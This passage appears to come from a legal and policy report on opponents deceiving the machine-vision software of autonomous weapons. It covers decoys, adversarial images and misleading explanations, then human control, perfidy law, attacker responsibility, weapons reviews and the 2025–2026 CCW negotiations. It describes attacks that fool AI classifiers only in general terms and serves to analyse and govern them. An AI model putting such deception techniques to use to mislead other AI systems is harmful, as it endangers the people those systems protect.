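The 60 percent in the example is also an average. It could describe a reviewer who catches every absurd mistake and none of the good imitations. Like the error rates from weapon trials, it would then be a poor predictor of how the reviewer would perform against an opponent who had learned which decoys get through.

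### What follows for human control

Some opponents of autonomous weapons argue that deception strengthens the case for banning them. They say nobody watches such a weapon closely enough to intervene, so a deception could go unnoticed until it is too late. A person might have sensed that something was wrong, as Petrov did, or recognized that a crowd was a funeral rather than a military unit. Even commanders who noticed the deception might not have time to stop the weapon, because it acts so fast.

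The argument is clearly right about a weapon that has no link to a human. It also identifies a real human advantage, since a person's understanding of what a funeral is doesn't depend on the image features that a classifier uses. But it compares the machine with a person who is performing well. The Patriot crews discovered their mistakes too late, as did the Russians who approved strikes on wooden launchers, if they discovered them at all. How much a ban would help depends on how many deceptions supervisors would catch. That could be most of them or very few, and no published experiment seems to have measured it with trained operators. The argument is strongest for attacks among civilians, where understanding what people are doing matters most.

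Amoroso and colleagues argue that deliberate attacks on machine vision change what human control requires, even for weapons that leave the decision to a person. An opponent can deceive the software that advises that person, who then makes a free choice based on false information.

Giving the human more information from the same software may not help either. One proposed remedy for opaque software is to make it explain its answers, for instance by marking the parts of a picture that led to a label. Amoroso and colleagues describe a laboratory result in which researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The software still labelled it a truck, but its explanation marked the cloudy sky behind the truck instead. An operator who relied on such explanations could reject a correct label, and an opponent might make a wrong label look well founded.

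They also point out that a system can be understandable and predictable until someone attacks it. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. A weapon might meet that standard throughout its trials and fail it as soon as a war starts, so commanders can't rely on a single check of its predictability.

These are good points, but the evidence for them comes from laboratories. Amoroso and colleagues go too far when they write that people are now systematically carrying out such attacks on AI systems in the real world. Their example is an experiment in which scientists shone a projector at a stop sign.

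There is also some tension between these points and the conclusion Amoroso and colleagues draw. They want a high standard of human control so that the human can still act as a fail-safe, but they have just shown that an opponent can corrupt what the human sees. Moving the decision from the software to a person does little good if that person knows only what the software has passed on. An officer who has a map, a second sensor of a different kind or a colleague with a view of the road may catch the mistake, even with no more formal authority than an officer who has only the screen.

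## Who is responsible when a deceived weapon hits the wrong target?

Suppose the officer who has only the screen approves the strike, the launcher turns out to be a farm trailer, and the people beside it die. One army misled the weapon that another army sent. The main treaty here is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that covers wars between states. More than 170 states have joined it, but the United States and Israel have not. Some of its rules still bind them as customary law, which comes from practices that states follow and accept as binding.

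### Ruses and perfidy

Armies may lawfully deceive each other. Article 37 of the Protocol lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as permitted ruses of war, so Ukraine's wooden rocket launchers were clearly lawful decoys.

The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting an enemy to trust that the law protects someone, intending to betray that trust. Soldiers commit perfidy if they raise a white flag and then shoot the people who come to accept their surrender. If such tricks became common, soldiers would stop honouring white flags, and people who really wanted to surrender would die.

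The ban on perfidy is fairly narrow. Price (2020), in the Harvard National Security Journal, gives the example of a force that sends a few soldiers out under a flag of truce only to delay the enemy. This doesn't break the ban, because nobody is killed or captured as a result. It does break a separate rule against misusing the flag, which applies whether or not anyone gets hurt. Article 38 protects the red cross and similar emblems in the same way.

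A decoy launcher draws attack and doesn't pose as anything legally protected, so using one can't be perfidy, whether it fools a person or a program. Cases are difficult when software classifies soldiers or military vehicles as protected, the weapon doesn't fire, and the soldiers or vehicles then attack.

### Can anyone betray a machine's trust?

The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, records a disagreement among its experts about a similar case, in which an enemy kills someone by sending a pacemaker false instructions that the device accepts as genuine. Most of the experts called this perfidy, but a minority replied that only a human can have confidence in something. Price sides with the minority. Article 37 refers to leading an adversary "to believe" something, and computers process information without believing it. The definitions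 of crimes used by the International Criminal Court (ICC) also require the perpetrator to have invited the confidence or belief of "one or more persons".

Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, reached much the same conclusion, as did Kwik (2024) in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a detailed legal study of countermeasures against AI. Kwik preferred to read "adversary" as meaning a human, because machines only carry out their programming, but thought the case for perfidy was stronger if a human operator called off a strike after seeing the false label.

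Both have since moved towards the opposite view. With Samuel White, they wrote the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), which describes a hypothetical convoy that an automated system classifies as medical and spares. The convoy then launches drones that kill the defenders. The three lawyers argue that the system relied on the false signal in the way that matters, because it held fire to obey the law. They warn that allowing this trick would create a "compliance paradox". The more carefully an army builds its weapons to respect protected people, the easier those weapons would be to exploit, so armies would have a reason to build weapons that ignore signs of protection.

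That is a good argument about the rule's purpose and may persuade states to accept the broader reading, but it is less useful for convicting anyone. The ICC's definitions of crimes still refer to persons, and its statute requires judges to interpret those definitions strictly and resolve any ambiguity in the accused's favor.

Price thinks other rules already cover much of the problem, since misusing the red cross is illegal even if no human sees it. But the Tallinn experts couldn't agree on whether a false Red Cross email address counts as misuse. A signal that only software associates with protection would be even harder to fit under that rule. Kwik also points out that deceivers may see only that the weapon didn't fire, without knowing which label its software chose, which makes it hard to show that they meant to abuse anyone's protection.

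### When misleading a weapon is itself an attack

The hardest case in Kwik's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Lieber Institute, 2024) is one where deception causes a weapon to fire on civilians. Kwik imagines an occupied town where the occupier's automated guns have never mistaken a villager for a soldier, until one day they shoot dozens of people coming home from the market. Investigators conclude that the enemy deliberately caused the mistake, and public outrage forces the occupier to withdraw the guns. Each side can blame the other for the attack, because the enemy did not fire the guns and the occupier did not choose to shoot villagers.

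Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Many lawyers now treat a cyber operation as an attack if it can foreseeably kill or injure people or damage property, even though computer code isn't violent in itself. Kwik applies this test to deceived weapons, where the object that misleads the software isn't violent in itself either. The definition can hardly exclude acts against villagers on the grounds that they are not "the adversary", because Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians.

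Responsibility depends largely on who counts as the attacker, because attackers have heavier duties, including the duty not to cause excessive harm to civilians. If the deceiver is only defending itself, it must still distinguish civilians from combatants and take constant care to spare civilians. Kwik concludes that it may not use a countermeasure that will obviously make a weapon strike indiscriminately in a crowded street. But in less obvious cases, it doesn't have to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.

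Article 58 also requires each party to protect civilians from the effects of attacks, but only civilians under its own control. The villagers in Kwik's example are under the occupier's control, so the article would give them little protection from the enemy outside. They would therefore gain much more than most civilians from a rule that treats the deceiver as an attacker.

Normally the army that uses a weapon is the attacker, even if misdirection makes its bomb miss. But if somebody takes over an enemy drone and fires it, that person becomes the attacker. Most deceptions fall between these cases, because the deceiver influences the weapon without controlling it. For these, Kwik starts from the Oslo Manual, a non-binding 2020 statement of the law by a group of experts. Under the manual, responsibility passes to a deceiver who knowingly turns the weapon on targets of their choice, or who intends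 it to hit civilians or fire indiscriminately. Responsibility stays with the weapon's owner if the deceiver only foresees indiscriminate fire, though the deceiver may still have failed in the duty of care.

William Boothby, who helped write the Tallinn Manual, uses "parry" for a countermeasure that turns violence away from its target without the defender choosing where it goes instead. The chaff that reportedly diverted Argentine missiles towards the Atlantic Conveyor would be a parry, and in Boothby's view the attack remained Argentina's.

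Kwik would treat the deceiver as an attacker whenever the harm was reasonably foreseeable, even if the deceiver didn't intend it. The weapon's owner often can't detect the deception before the weapon fires, so the deceiver may be the only one able to protect nearby civilians. Kwik's approach and the Oslo Manual's lead to the same result in the occupied town, because the enemy wanted the villagers to die. They lead to different results when a deceiver only wants the other side to waste its shots but knows that some may hit houses.

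This reasoning is hard to confine to AI. Kwik justifies the stricter rule on the grounds that people often can't perceive these countermeasures, but Russian crews couldn't recognise the wooden launchers through a drone's camera either. A force that puts a plywood launcher beside inhabited houses can foresee the harm a missile would do there. Either that force is attacking the houses, a conclusion that would surprise most soldiers, or Kwik needs another reason to treat deceiving a classifier differently from deceiving a person. Under Article 37, a ruse is lawful only if it breaks no other rule, so calling decoys ruses doesn't settle the matter.

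Foreseeability also depends on what the deceiver can predict, and the experiments suggest that this is often not much. Only one of the FlyTrap umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and most of the cars in the Irvine tests read the altered signs correctly. Kwik accepts that a deceiver doesn't become an attacker if the consequences are too uncertain, for example if the harm depends on how the other side chooses to use the weapon a month later. So in many first attempts, the weapon's owner would remain the only attacker. A deceiver who has already seen the same deception kill civilians would have much less of an excuse.

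If a countermeasure only hides soldiers from a weapon, Kwik would usually not call it an attack, because it makes the weapon less violent. Kwik is also inclined to think that making software detect imaginary civilians around a military site isn't human shielding, since it puts no real civilian in danger. The tactic could endanger real civilians later, though, if the other side stopped trusting its software's detections of civilians.

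### What the army that sent the weapon owes

Under Article 51(8), a deceiver's violation doesn't release the other side from its own duties, so both armies can be responsible for the same deaths.

Under Article 57, the people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. "Feasible" generally means what is practicable in the circumstances, and lawyers judge commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time. An honest mistake can therefore be lawful even if civilians die.

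How much checking is feasible depends partly on what other information the commander could have consulted. An army that had independent information, and time to use it, will find it hard to argue that a label on a screen was enough. The duty to cancel an attack is harder to apply to a weapon that has lost its link to its operator, because nobody can call it back when the mistake becomes apparent. Any real precautions therefore have to come before launch.

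The Protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status, and it makes a similar presumption for houses, schools and places of worship. But deceived software may still report high confidence. Kwik reports that the classifier in the turtle experiment labelled the turtle a rifle with around 90 percent certainty. An army that measured doubt only by its software's confidence score would be relying on a number the deceiver had influenced.

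A commander today can hardly claim never to have heard that autonomous weapons can be deceived. Kwik cites NATO's 2021 AI strategy and a January 2023 US directive on autonomous weapons as signs that military organisations regard such deception as a major concern. Amoroso and colleagues wrote about it for diplomats in 2022.

An army may know that opponents can deceive machine vision without knowing that a particular trailer will deceive a particular weapon. Kwik would hold the weapon's owner responsible only for deceptions that it could foresee and identify. Commanders may rely on a weapon that has passed its legal review, as long as they watch for signs in the field that someone is misleading it. This seems fair to an officer who meets a new deception, but it gives armies a reason not to investigate their strikes, because those that don't will see few such signs. The rule works only if ignorance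 doesn't excuse an army that failed to investigate, and the duty of constant care is probably broad enough to require investigation.

### Reviewing weapons before use

Article 36 requires a state that develops or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit using the weapon in some or all circumstances. The ICRC says reviewers must apply the general rules for all weapons and any specific to the weapon under review, so they must consider whether soldiers can distinguish civilians from military targets when using it.

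Article 36 doesn't mention deception, but reviewers who ignored it would miss some of the circumstances in which armies will use the weapon. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) lists deliberate attacks on AI, such as making software mistake a school bus for a military vehicle, among the main challenges for reviewers. Buchan says engineers should convince the reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewers may have to limit the weapon to defence or predictable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. If these restrictions aren't enough, the reviewers may conclude that nobody can use the weapon lawfully.

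A weapon isn't illegal just because an enemy can deceive it, since enemies can deceive soldiers with rifles too. American reviewers ask whether a weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and one that usually hits the right kind of target probably isn't. Conditions on its use seem more likely than a ban. But requiring human control would help only to the extent that the human is likely to notice the deception.

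Many states may not review their weapons. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. The United States and Israel do, although neither has joined the Protocol. Most reviews are secret, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly states test for deception.

Software updates make the duty harder to apply. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describes a scenario that lawyers and engineers discussed in May 2025. In it, an enemy puts tyres on its tanks, targeting software stops recognising the tanks, and engineers update the software. Such updates may have to reach the front within hours. The US Army requires a new legal review if soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects, and one central office does these reviews. McKee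 and Colclough think this office can't keep up, and suggest allowing lawyers closer to the front to do preliminary reviews.

Buchan would require a new review only after a material change. But an update can change whom a weapon endangers without changing its purpose. Software trained to recognise tanks covered with tyres might also start labelling a lorry loaded with tyres as a tank. That looks like a change in the weapon's effects, and a quick test on civilian vehicles would be a sensible minimum before anyone uses the new version.

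### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some lawyers think that nobody may be legally to blame when a machine makes the fatal mistake. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) gives misread sensor data as one reason no human may meet the threshold for criminal liability. Others reply that the existing duties on commanders and states are enough. The answer depends on what each person knew, and on whether the aim is to punish someone or to hold a state responsible.

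The law is clearest when the deceiver wanted civilians to die. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, imagines a specialist who corrupts an enemy's targeting software so that it strikes hospitals and refugee shelters. If the deception counts as an attack, Coco would treat the specialist as the direct perpetrator of a war crime, much like someone who fired the weapon. The law has no gap here, though a prosecutor would still have to show who corrupted the software and why.

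Coco also imagines a general who uses a weapon in a city despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for combatants before. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians, so it was enough that the accused knowingly accepted the risk. The ICC normally requires intent and knowledge, which means the general would have to want the deaths or be aware that they would occur "in the ordinary course of events". The ICC might therefore acquit a general whom the Yugoslavia tribunal could have convicted.

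It isn't obvious how to apply the ICC's test to error rates. If the general knows that the weapon makes this mistake in one attack in a hundred, the mistake is unlikely in any single attack. But over 500 attacks, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or more than 99 percent, if the errors are independent. A court would have to decide whether to consider one attack or all 500. An army that fires 500 ordinary missiles also knows that a few will go astray, and that alone doesn't make its commanders guilty of attacking civilians. A deceived weapon differs from a stray missile, though, because it may hit exactly what it aimed at.

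The case for a responsibility gap is strongest when people were merely careless. An engineer may have skipped a test or a commander may have missed a warning, but negligence is generally not enough for a war crime. National military law may still punish them, though usually for a lesser offence.

Command responsibility can make commanders liable for crimes that they should have known about and failed to prevent, but only if subordinates committed them. Spadaro, in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, argues that control over a weapon differs from authority over people. Coco adds that a machine can't commit a crime, so there is no crime for the commander to have prevented. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, propose adapting the doctrine and the rules on accomplices to AI. This would change the law, and judges could not fairly apply the change to earlier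 conduct.

State responsibility avoids many of these problems. Pacholska (2022) takes this approach in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* and calls the responsibility gap only ostensible. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. It generally doesn't matter which engineer or officer was at fault, or whether any of them committed a crime. This argument is strongest against a state that skipped its weapons review or kept using a weapon after learning of a deception.

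However, a state is responsible only if it broke a rule. If its forces did everything feasible and a new kind of deception still fooled their weapon, they may have broken none. The deceiver's state may be responsible instead, but again only if it broke a rule. The Oslo Manual accepts that when two sides contest control of a weapon, it may be impossible to attribute responsibility to either.

The law has always allowed for some blameless mistakes, and a human crew that fires at a convincing decoy may have made one. But if a whole batch of weapons shares one weakness, the law might excuse every mistaken attack they make before the first one is reported.

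Anyone who brings a claim will also need evidence. White, Kwik and Velenczei expect that proving a deliberate deception by an AI system will require access to the system and to its makers' design decisions. The army that owned the deceived weapon has the rest of the evidence, if any record survived, and both armies may have good reason to keep their evidence secret.

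## Do the proposed international rules deal with deception?

The drafters of Additional Protocol I, completed in 1977, weren't thinking of software that chooses targets. Since 2014, states have been discussing new rules for weapons that use such software under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they agreed in 2016 to set up the present forum, a Group of Governmental Experts that meets in Geneva. Any of the CCW's 128 member states can block a text, because the CCW works by consensus.

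### "Hacking or data spoofing"

Deception came up early in the talks, but only in one phrase of the 11 non-binding guiding principles that member states adopted in 2019. Under one principle, states that develop or buy an autonomous weapon should consider safeguards, including cyber-security against "hacking or data spoofing". They should also consider physical security, the risk that terrorists will acquire the weapon and the risk that it will spread to more countries. The principle is mostly about keeping the wrong people away from the weapon and out of its software.

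Someone can deceive a targeting system by putting an object in view of its camera, without getting near the weapon or into its software. Engineers usually use "spoofing" for sending a system false data that it accepts as genuine, such as a fake satellite-navigation signal. One defence is a digital signature, which can show that a message came from the right satellite and that nobody changed it on the way. A picture of a wooden rocket launcher would pass any check of this kind, because the camera recorded what was there and the file reached the software intact.

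A state could reasonably read "data spoofing" as including decoys. Like a fake navigation signal, a decoy works from outside the system without a break-in, and a picture is a kind of data. But a state that encrypted its links, secured its networks and never tested its weapon against a decoy could also claim to have followed the principle, and critics would find little in the wording to dispute that claim.

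### The draft of December 2025

From 2024 the experts worked on a "rolling text", a draft that their Dutch Chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised during the talks. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists one version from 18 December 2025 and others from 5 June, 7 July and 3 September 2026, followed by the final report. The December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was provisional, and no part of it would count as agreed until everyone had agreed to the whole text.

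That draft has no provision on deliberate deception by an opponent. The word "countermeasures" appears once, in a clause that would let states keep a few unlawful autonomous weapons for training and for developing countermeasures. The clause would help armies defeat such weapons but would place no obligations on the armies that use them.

A general clause in the draft rules may cover deception without naming it, but only for weapons that the draft covers. The draft's definition of those weapons is close to the American one, so a system that can only propose targets for a person to approve falls outside it. The rules would not help an officer who approves a strike on a farm trailer that such a system has mislabelled, though the ordinary law of armed conflict would still apply.

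### Effects that nobody can anticipate

The clause that comes closest to covering deception prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances of its use. Those circumstances surely include the enemy. If an army knows that its opponent has learned to make the weapon attack the wrong vehicles, it can hardly claim to anticipate what the weapon will hit.

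The draft doesn't settle how precisely a commander has to anticipate the effects of an attack. In the earlier example of 100 weapons that share one weakness, the commander knows that five will fail on average, but that in any one attack either all or none will. The commander meets the standard if an accurate average is enough, but not if the standard requires predicting roughly how many strikes will go wrong in a particular attack. The second reading seems to fit the draft's purpose better, since the danger to people near the target depends on what happens in that attack, not on the average across many.

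The clause would be more workable if it were read to cover only deceptions that an army knows about or should expect. If it covered every possible deception, an opponent could make a weapon unlawful by finding a way to mislead it, even if its owner had no means of knowing. Under the narrower reading, a weapon that was lawful when a war began could become unlawful a week later, once reports of a successful decoy had come in. This would give armies some reason to withdraw or restrict a weapon quickly.

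### Limits that don't depend on recognition

The December draft also requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It lists measures states should take to provide this, including limits on target types, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of engagements.

A decoy in front of a weapon's camera can defeat some of these limits but not others. The weapon uses a clock to keep to a time limit and its navigation system to stay within an area, so the decoy affects neither. But it uses recognition software to keep to a list of permitted target types, and the decoy is meant to fool that software. In practice, an order to attack only rocket launchers limits the weapon to whatever its software labels as a rocket launcher. The draft's further restriction to "military objects" has the same weakness when the weapon has to apply it on its own.

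Limiting the area where a weapon may be used can greatly reduce the danger from deception, even if the weapon gets no better at recognizing targets. In an invented example, an opponent deceives a weapon in one attack in five. If 1 percent of the objects it might wrongly hit in an empty training area have people beside them, deception endangers people in 0.2 percent of attacks (0.2 × 0.01). If 50 percent do in a town, deception endangers people in 10 percent of attacks, fifty times as many. An opponent may put decoys where a wrong hit would endanger the most people, but a commander can still know something about an area without knowing anything about the decoys in it.

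Limiting the number of engagements also helps, but a limit of one per weapon still allows 100 weapons with a shared weakness to make 100 mistaken strikes at once. If the army sends them in groups of ten and checks the results before sending more, the worst case falls to ten mistaken strikes and the average falls from five to 0.5, provided the check reveals the mistake. The draft refers to the number of engagements that autonomous weapons "can undertake autonomously" but doesn't specify whether the limit applies to one weapon or to a whole operation.

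Two other measures would help less against deception. Under the first, states should ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. But a deceived weapon can attack the wrong target without changing its parameters, because it is following its instructions with a false label for the target. The rule might still stop an opponent from gradually corrupting the behaviour of a weapon that learns during combat. Under the second, states should be able to deactivate a weapon in time, or else build in a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it. Deactivation requires somebody to notice the deception and have a working link to the weapon. A self-destruct timer can't detect a wrong target, though it would eventually end the mission.

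### Testing and automation bias

States should also make sure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, in part by testing it with "realistic simulations" of its use in operational environments. A tester could well conclude that this clause calls for decoys, since a real enemy would try to mislead the weapon, but a test that only included fog, snow and failing light could also be called realistic.

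Test results are a poor guide to how a weapon will perform when an opponent chooses what its sensors detect. This is true even of 1,000 independent trials without a mistake, which would normally put the error rate below about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. The drafters could have modeled a clearer clause on the US directive on autonomous weapons, which already refers to adaptive adversaries and their countermeasures when it calls for realistic testing.

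The draft asks states to prevent and reduce automation bias as far as possible. That could help a supervisor who would otherwise accept a false label without looking. It would not have helped the Russians who mistook wooden launchers for real ones, because they weren't deferring to a machine. A separate clause covers only "unintended bias", including bias in data sets. It fits deception badly because an opponent causes the error on purpose, even if the weakness they exploit came from poor training pictures.

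The draft's accountability provisions call for clear interfaces, guidance and training to reduce the risk of "unintended engagements". A strike on a trailer that the software misidentified as a launcher is an unintended engagement, whoever caused the error. States would also have to investigate incidents that may involve violations of IHL. An army that investigated only those incidents would miss many useful warnings, because hitting a plywood launcher in an empty field does not violate IHL. It might not discover a weakness until the weapon killed somebody.

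### Rules for the deceiver

Nearly all these duties fall on the state that develops or uses the weapon. One possible exception is a sentence that prohibits making civilians "the object of an attack by LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapon systems). It doesn't specify whose weapon, so read literally, it would cover the enemy in Kwik's occupied town, who deliberately caused the occupier's guns to shoot villagers.

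The drafters were probably thinking of the weapon's owner, and the sentence mostly repeats existing law. It also doesn't resolve the harder case, in which a deceiver only wants the other side to waste its ammunition but can foresee that some of it will hit houses. That deceiver hasn't made the people in those houses the object of an attack in the usual sense.

### What changed by September 2026

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after some late changes. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but finds that it leaves open key questions about the definition.

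The December draft described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components. The adopted text refers to weapons and components "operating together", which Sari thinks could cover a much looser network, such as a distant sensor sending data to an analysis program, which then feeds a weapon. The Chair maintained that the meaning was essentially the same. If Sari is right, the change could help address deception, since lawyers reviewing the weapon might also have to consider how an enemy could mislead the distant sensor. Sari doubts that states necessarily intended such reviews.

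The definition now also depends on what a weapon "is capable of". According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair said for the record on the afternoon before the adoption that a weapon's purpose or primary function doesn't matter. The definition would therefore cover a drone that normally waits for approval but can attack without it, even if its makers intended it for supervised use.

The Chair also distinguished between attacks whose planners have picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, and attacks in which the weapon is given a category and chooses targets within it. Only a weapon that chooses within a category clearly falls under the definition. The apparent aim is to exclude weapons that merely follow a target people have chosen. But if deception misleads its tracker, such a weapon may leave that target and pursue something nobody chose, as a weapon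 covered by the rules might. One could argue that this makes it "capable of" selecting a target alone. That would stretch the definition to almost any guided weapon, and states that wanted the exclusion would be unlikely to accept it.

#### Control and human judgement

The wording on the human role changed too. In a statement from 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". In a United Nations transcript from the final session, another delegation wanted to keep "human control" so that courts could determine who was responsible for a violation. The final phrase appears to be "control and human judgement", with "human" attached only to judgement, based on how Türkiye and the Chair later described the text. The South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21 reported in *‘인간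 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that wording on human control had been dropped.

The change may be small in practice, since a person still has to exercise judgement. But the new wording makes it easier to argue that limits built into the software count as control. That argument is weakest when an opponent has misled the software, because a limit on target types then depends on a label the opponent has influenced.

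#### Prohibitions, limits and tests

The best account of the other late changes is the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the session on 3 September, when the Chair presented a revised draft. The Chair listed no change to the prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, but deleted another paragraph because some states thought that "shall" read like a treaty and that "should" might weaken their existing duties. Austria regretted losing this paragraph, which dealt with manufacturing among other things. It evidently replaced the December clause on keeping unlawful weapons, so the only reference to countermeasures was probably deleted too.

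The July draft already no longer contained a restriction from the December draft, which had confined autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from August, objects to this change. The ICRC argued that a tank is much less likely than a requisitioned bus to have become civilian by the time a weapon hits it. This is a good argument about how a target's status changes over time, but the restriction would help less against deception, since a weapon confined to tanks will still attack a tractor that its software labels as a tank. The Chair did not list the restriction among the changes of 3 September.

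Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that some participants in a January consultation regretted that the December draft omitted earlier wording on predictability and reliability. That wording had returned by July. The ICRC's paper describes requirements that a weapon be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, along with tests in "realistic and variable" environments. "Variable" is an improvement, though a tester could still satisfy it by changing only the weather and terrain. "Reliable" might do more to address deception if states took it to mean reliable against an opponent and not only on average.

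In September, some states objected that certain terms, probably including these four, had no agreed meaning in international humanitarian law. The Chair kept the paragraph and added explanations. Because understanding is hard to guarantee, the Chair also replaced a requirement that people understand the weapon with one that its use and effects "can be understood". An army might meet the new standard by recording a known weakness in a manual that the operator hasn't read.

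A few days after the adoption, the Chair summarised the agreed text for a preparatory committee, as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript shows. The summary covers the definition, the prohibitions, human judgement, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and accountability, but not deception by an opponent. A summary could omit a short clause, but a new duty to prepare for deception would have been a substantial addition, and neither Sari's analysis nor the states that commented afterwards mention one.

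The text is also not binding. France reminded the other delegations that it was a collection of elements for a possible instrument, not a treaty. Austria told the preparatory committee that a few states had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the result was well below its expectations. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), also found that the text did not fully reflect the progress made, but thought it was enough to begin negotiations.

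### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November, gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. It left open whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The legal news site Jurist reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented a mandate to negotiate a treaty. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward".

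A treaty would make it harder for a state to skip testing a weapon against deception when it wanted the weapon quickly. But deceptions and the software they target can change within weeks, and states amend treaties slowly. Detailed tests would probably fit better in a technical annex or a voluntary standard that experts could revise, perhaps under a treaty that required states to do the testing.

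The United States favoured voluntary norms. Its own directive shows that a state can adopt fairly specific rules on countermeasures without a treaty, but these rules bind only that state, and it can change them.

Russia maintains that existing law already governs these weapons and sees no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions. It told the preparatory committee that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It also called human control important but insisted that each state should decide what form it takes. Russia is partly right about deception, because the duties to verify targets and take precautions still apply when a weapon is deceived. But lawyers disagree about when a deceiver becomes an attacker and whether anyone can betray a machine's trust, and leaving the forms of control to each state would not settle those disagreements.

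Türkiye joined the September consensus on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and should not lead to a binding treaty. It also stated that the references to control and human judgement don't require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. This reading is probably right, because the text defines autonomous weapons as ones that can attack without a person intervening. A duty of constant control would therefore come close to banning all the weapons the text is meant to regulate. In 2025, the Chair had already asked whether a person could exercise control before the weapon selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

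On that reading, a human might not be watching when the weapon encounters a decoy, so protection depends on the limits set and tests done before launch. Türkiye added that the text should not oblige anyone to share source code or training data. States have obvious reasons to keep these secret, but investigators may need them to prove that someone deceived a weapon.

#### The case for a treaty

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. They and their supporters argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to discuss the subject would settle none of the open questions, and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. The concern about differing interpretations applies to testing for deception, since one state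 may try hundreds of decoys and another none while both describe their tests as realistic.

Support for negotiations had grown over the previous year, though the published totals measure different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that Brazil spoke for 42 states in September 2025 when it called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on that text, 66 of them CCW members. During the Review Conference it counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Being open to negotiation is a weaker commitment than accepting a particular draft. The 98 may also include states outside the CCW, as the earlier count did, so it shouldn't be read as a share of the CCW's 128 members.

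The ICRC regretted that the conference failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty. It wants a treaty to go beyond existing law by banning autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or whose target profiles represent people. Stop Killer Robots also wants a ban on anti-personnel systems and criticised the new mandate for delaying it.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would reduce the harm from deception, although the proposal doesn't mention deception. In Kwik's occupied town, an occupier that obeyed the ban would have no autonomous anti-personnel guns for an enemy to turn on the villagers. The ban would do less to protect people standing beside a vehicle that a weapon has mistaken for a tank. It would also rule out uses that some armies consider valuable, such as guarding a perimeter, which helps explain why the proposal hasn't achieved consensus.

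### Did anyone raise deception?

None of these states or organisations seems to have raised deception by an opponent in the public debate over the final text. The subject does not appear in Türkiye's statement, Russia's or Austria's remarks to the preparatory committee, the ICRC's August paper, the Human Rights Watch statement of 1 September, or Jurist's account of the Review Conference.

Some statements on the proposed rules came close to addressing deception. In March, Stop Killer Robots warned that testers could not reliably test more complex systems and that automation bias threatened human control (*Box IV*, 2026). The ICRC's insistence on predictability is also relevant, and Amoroso and colleagues told diplomats in 2022 that a weapon may be predictable only until someone attacks it. But these arguments concern weapons that are hard to understand, and an opponent can also find a scene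 in which a simple, thoroughly tested weapon fails.

Delegates may have discussed deception outside the formal sessions that the transcripts cover, since the Chair sent the paragraphs on human control to an informal evening meeting on 3 September. Some may have thought that the general wording was enough, or that a clause about one kind of failure would soon look dated.

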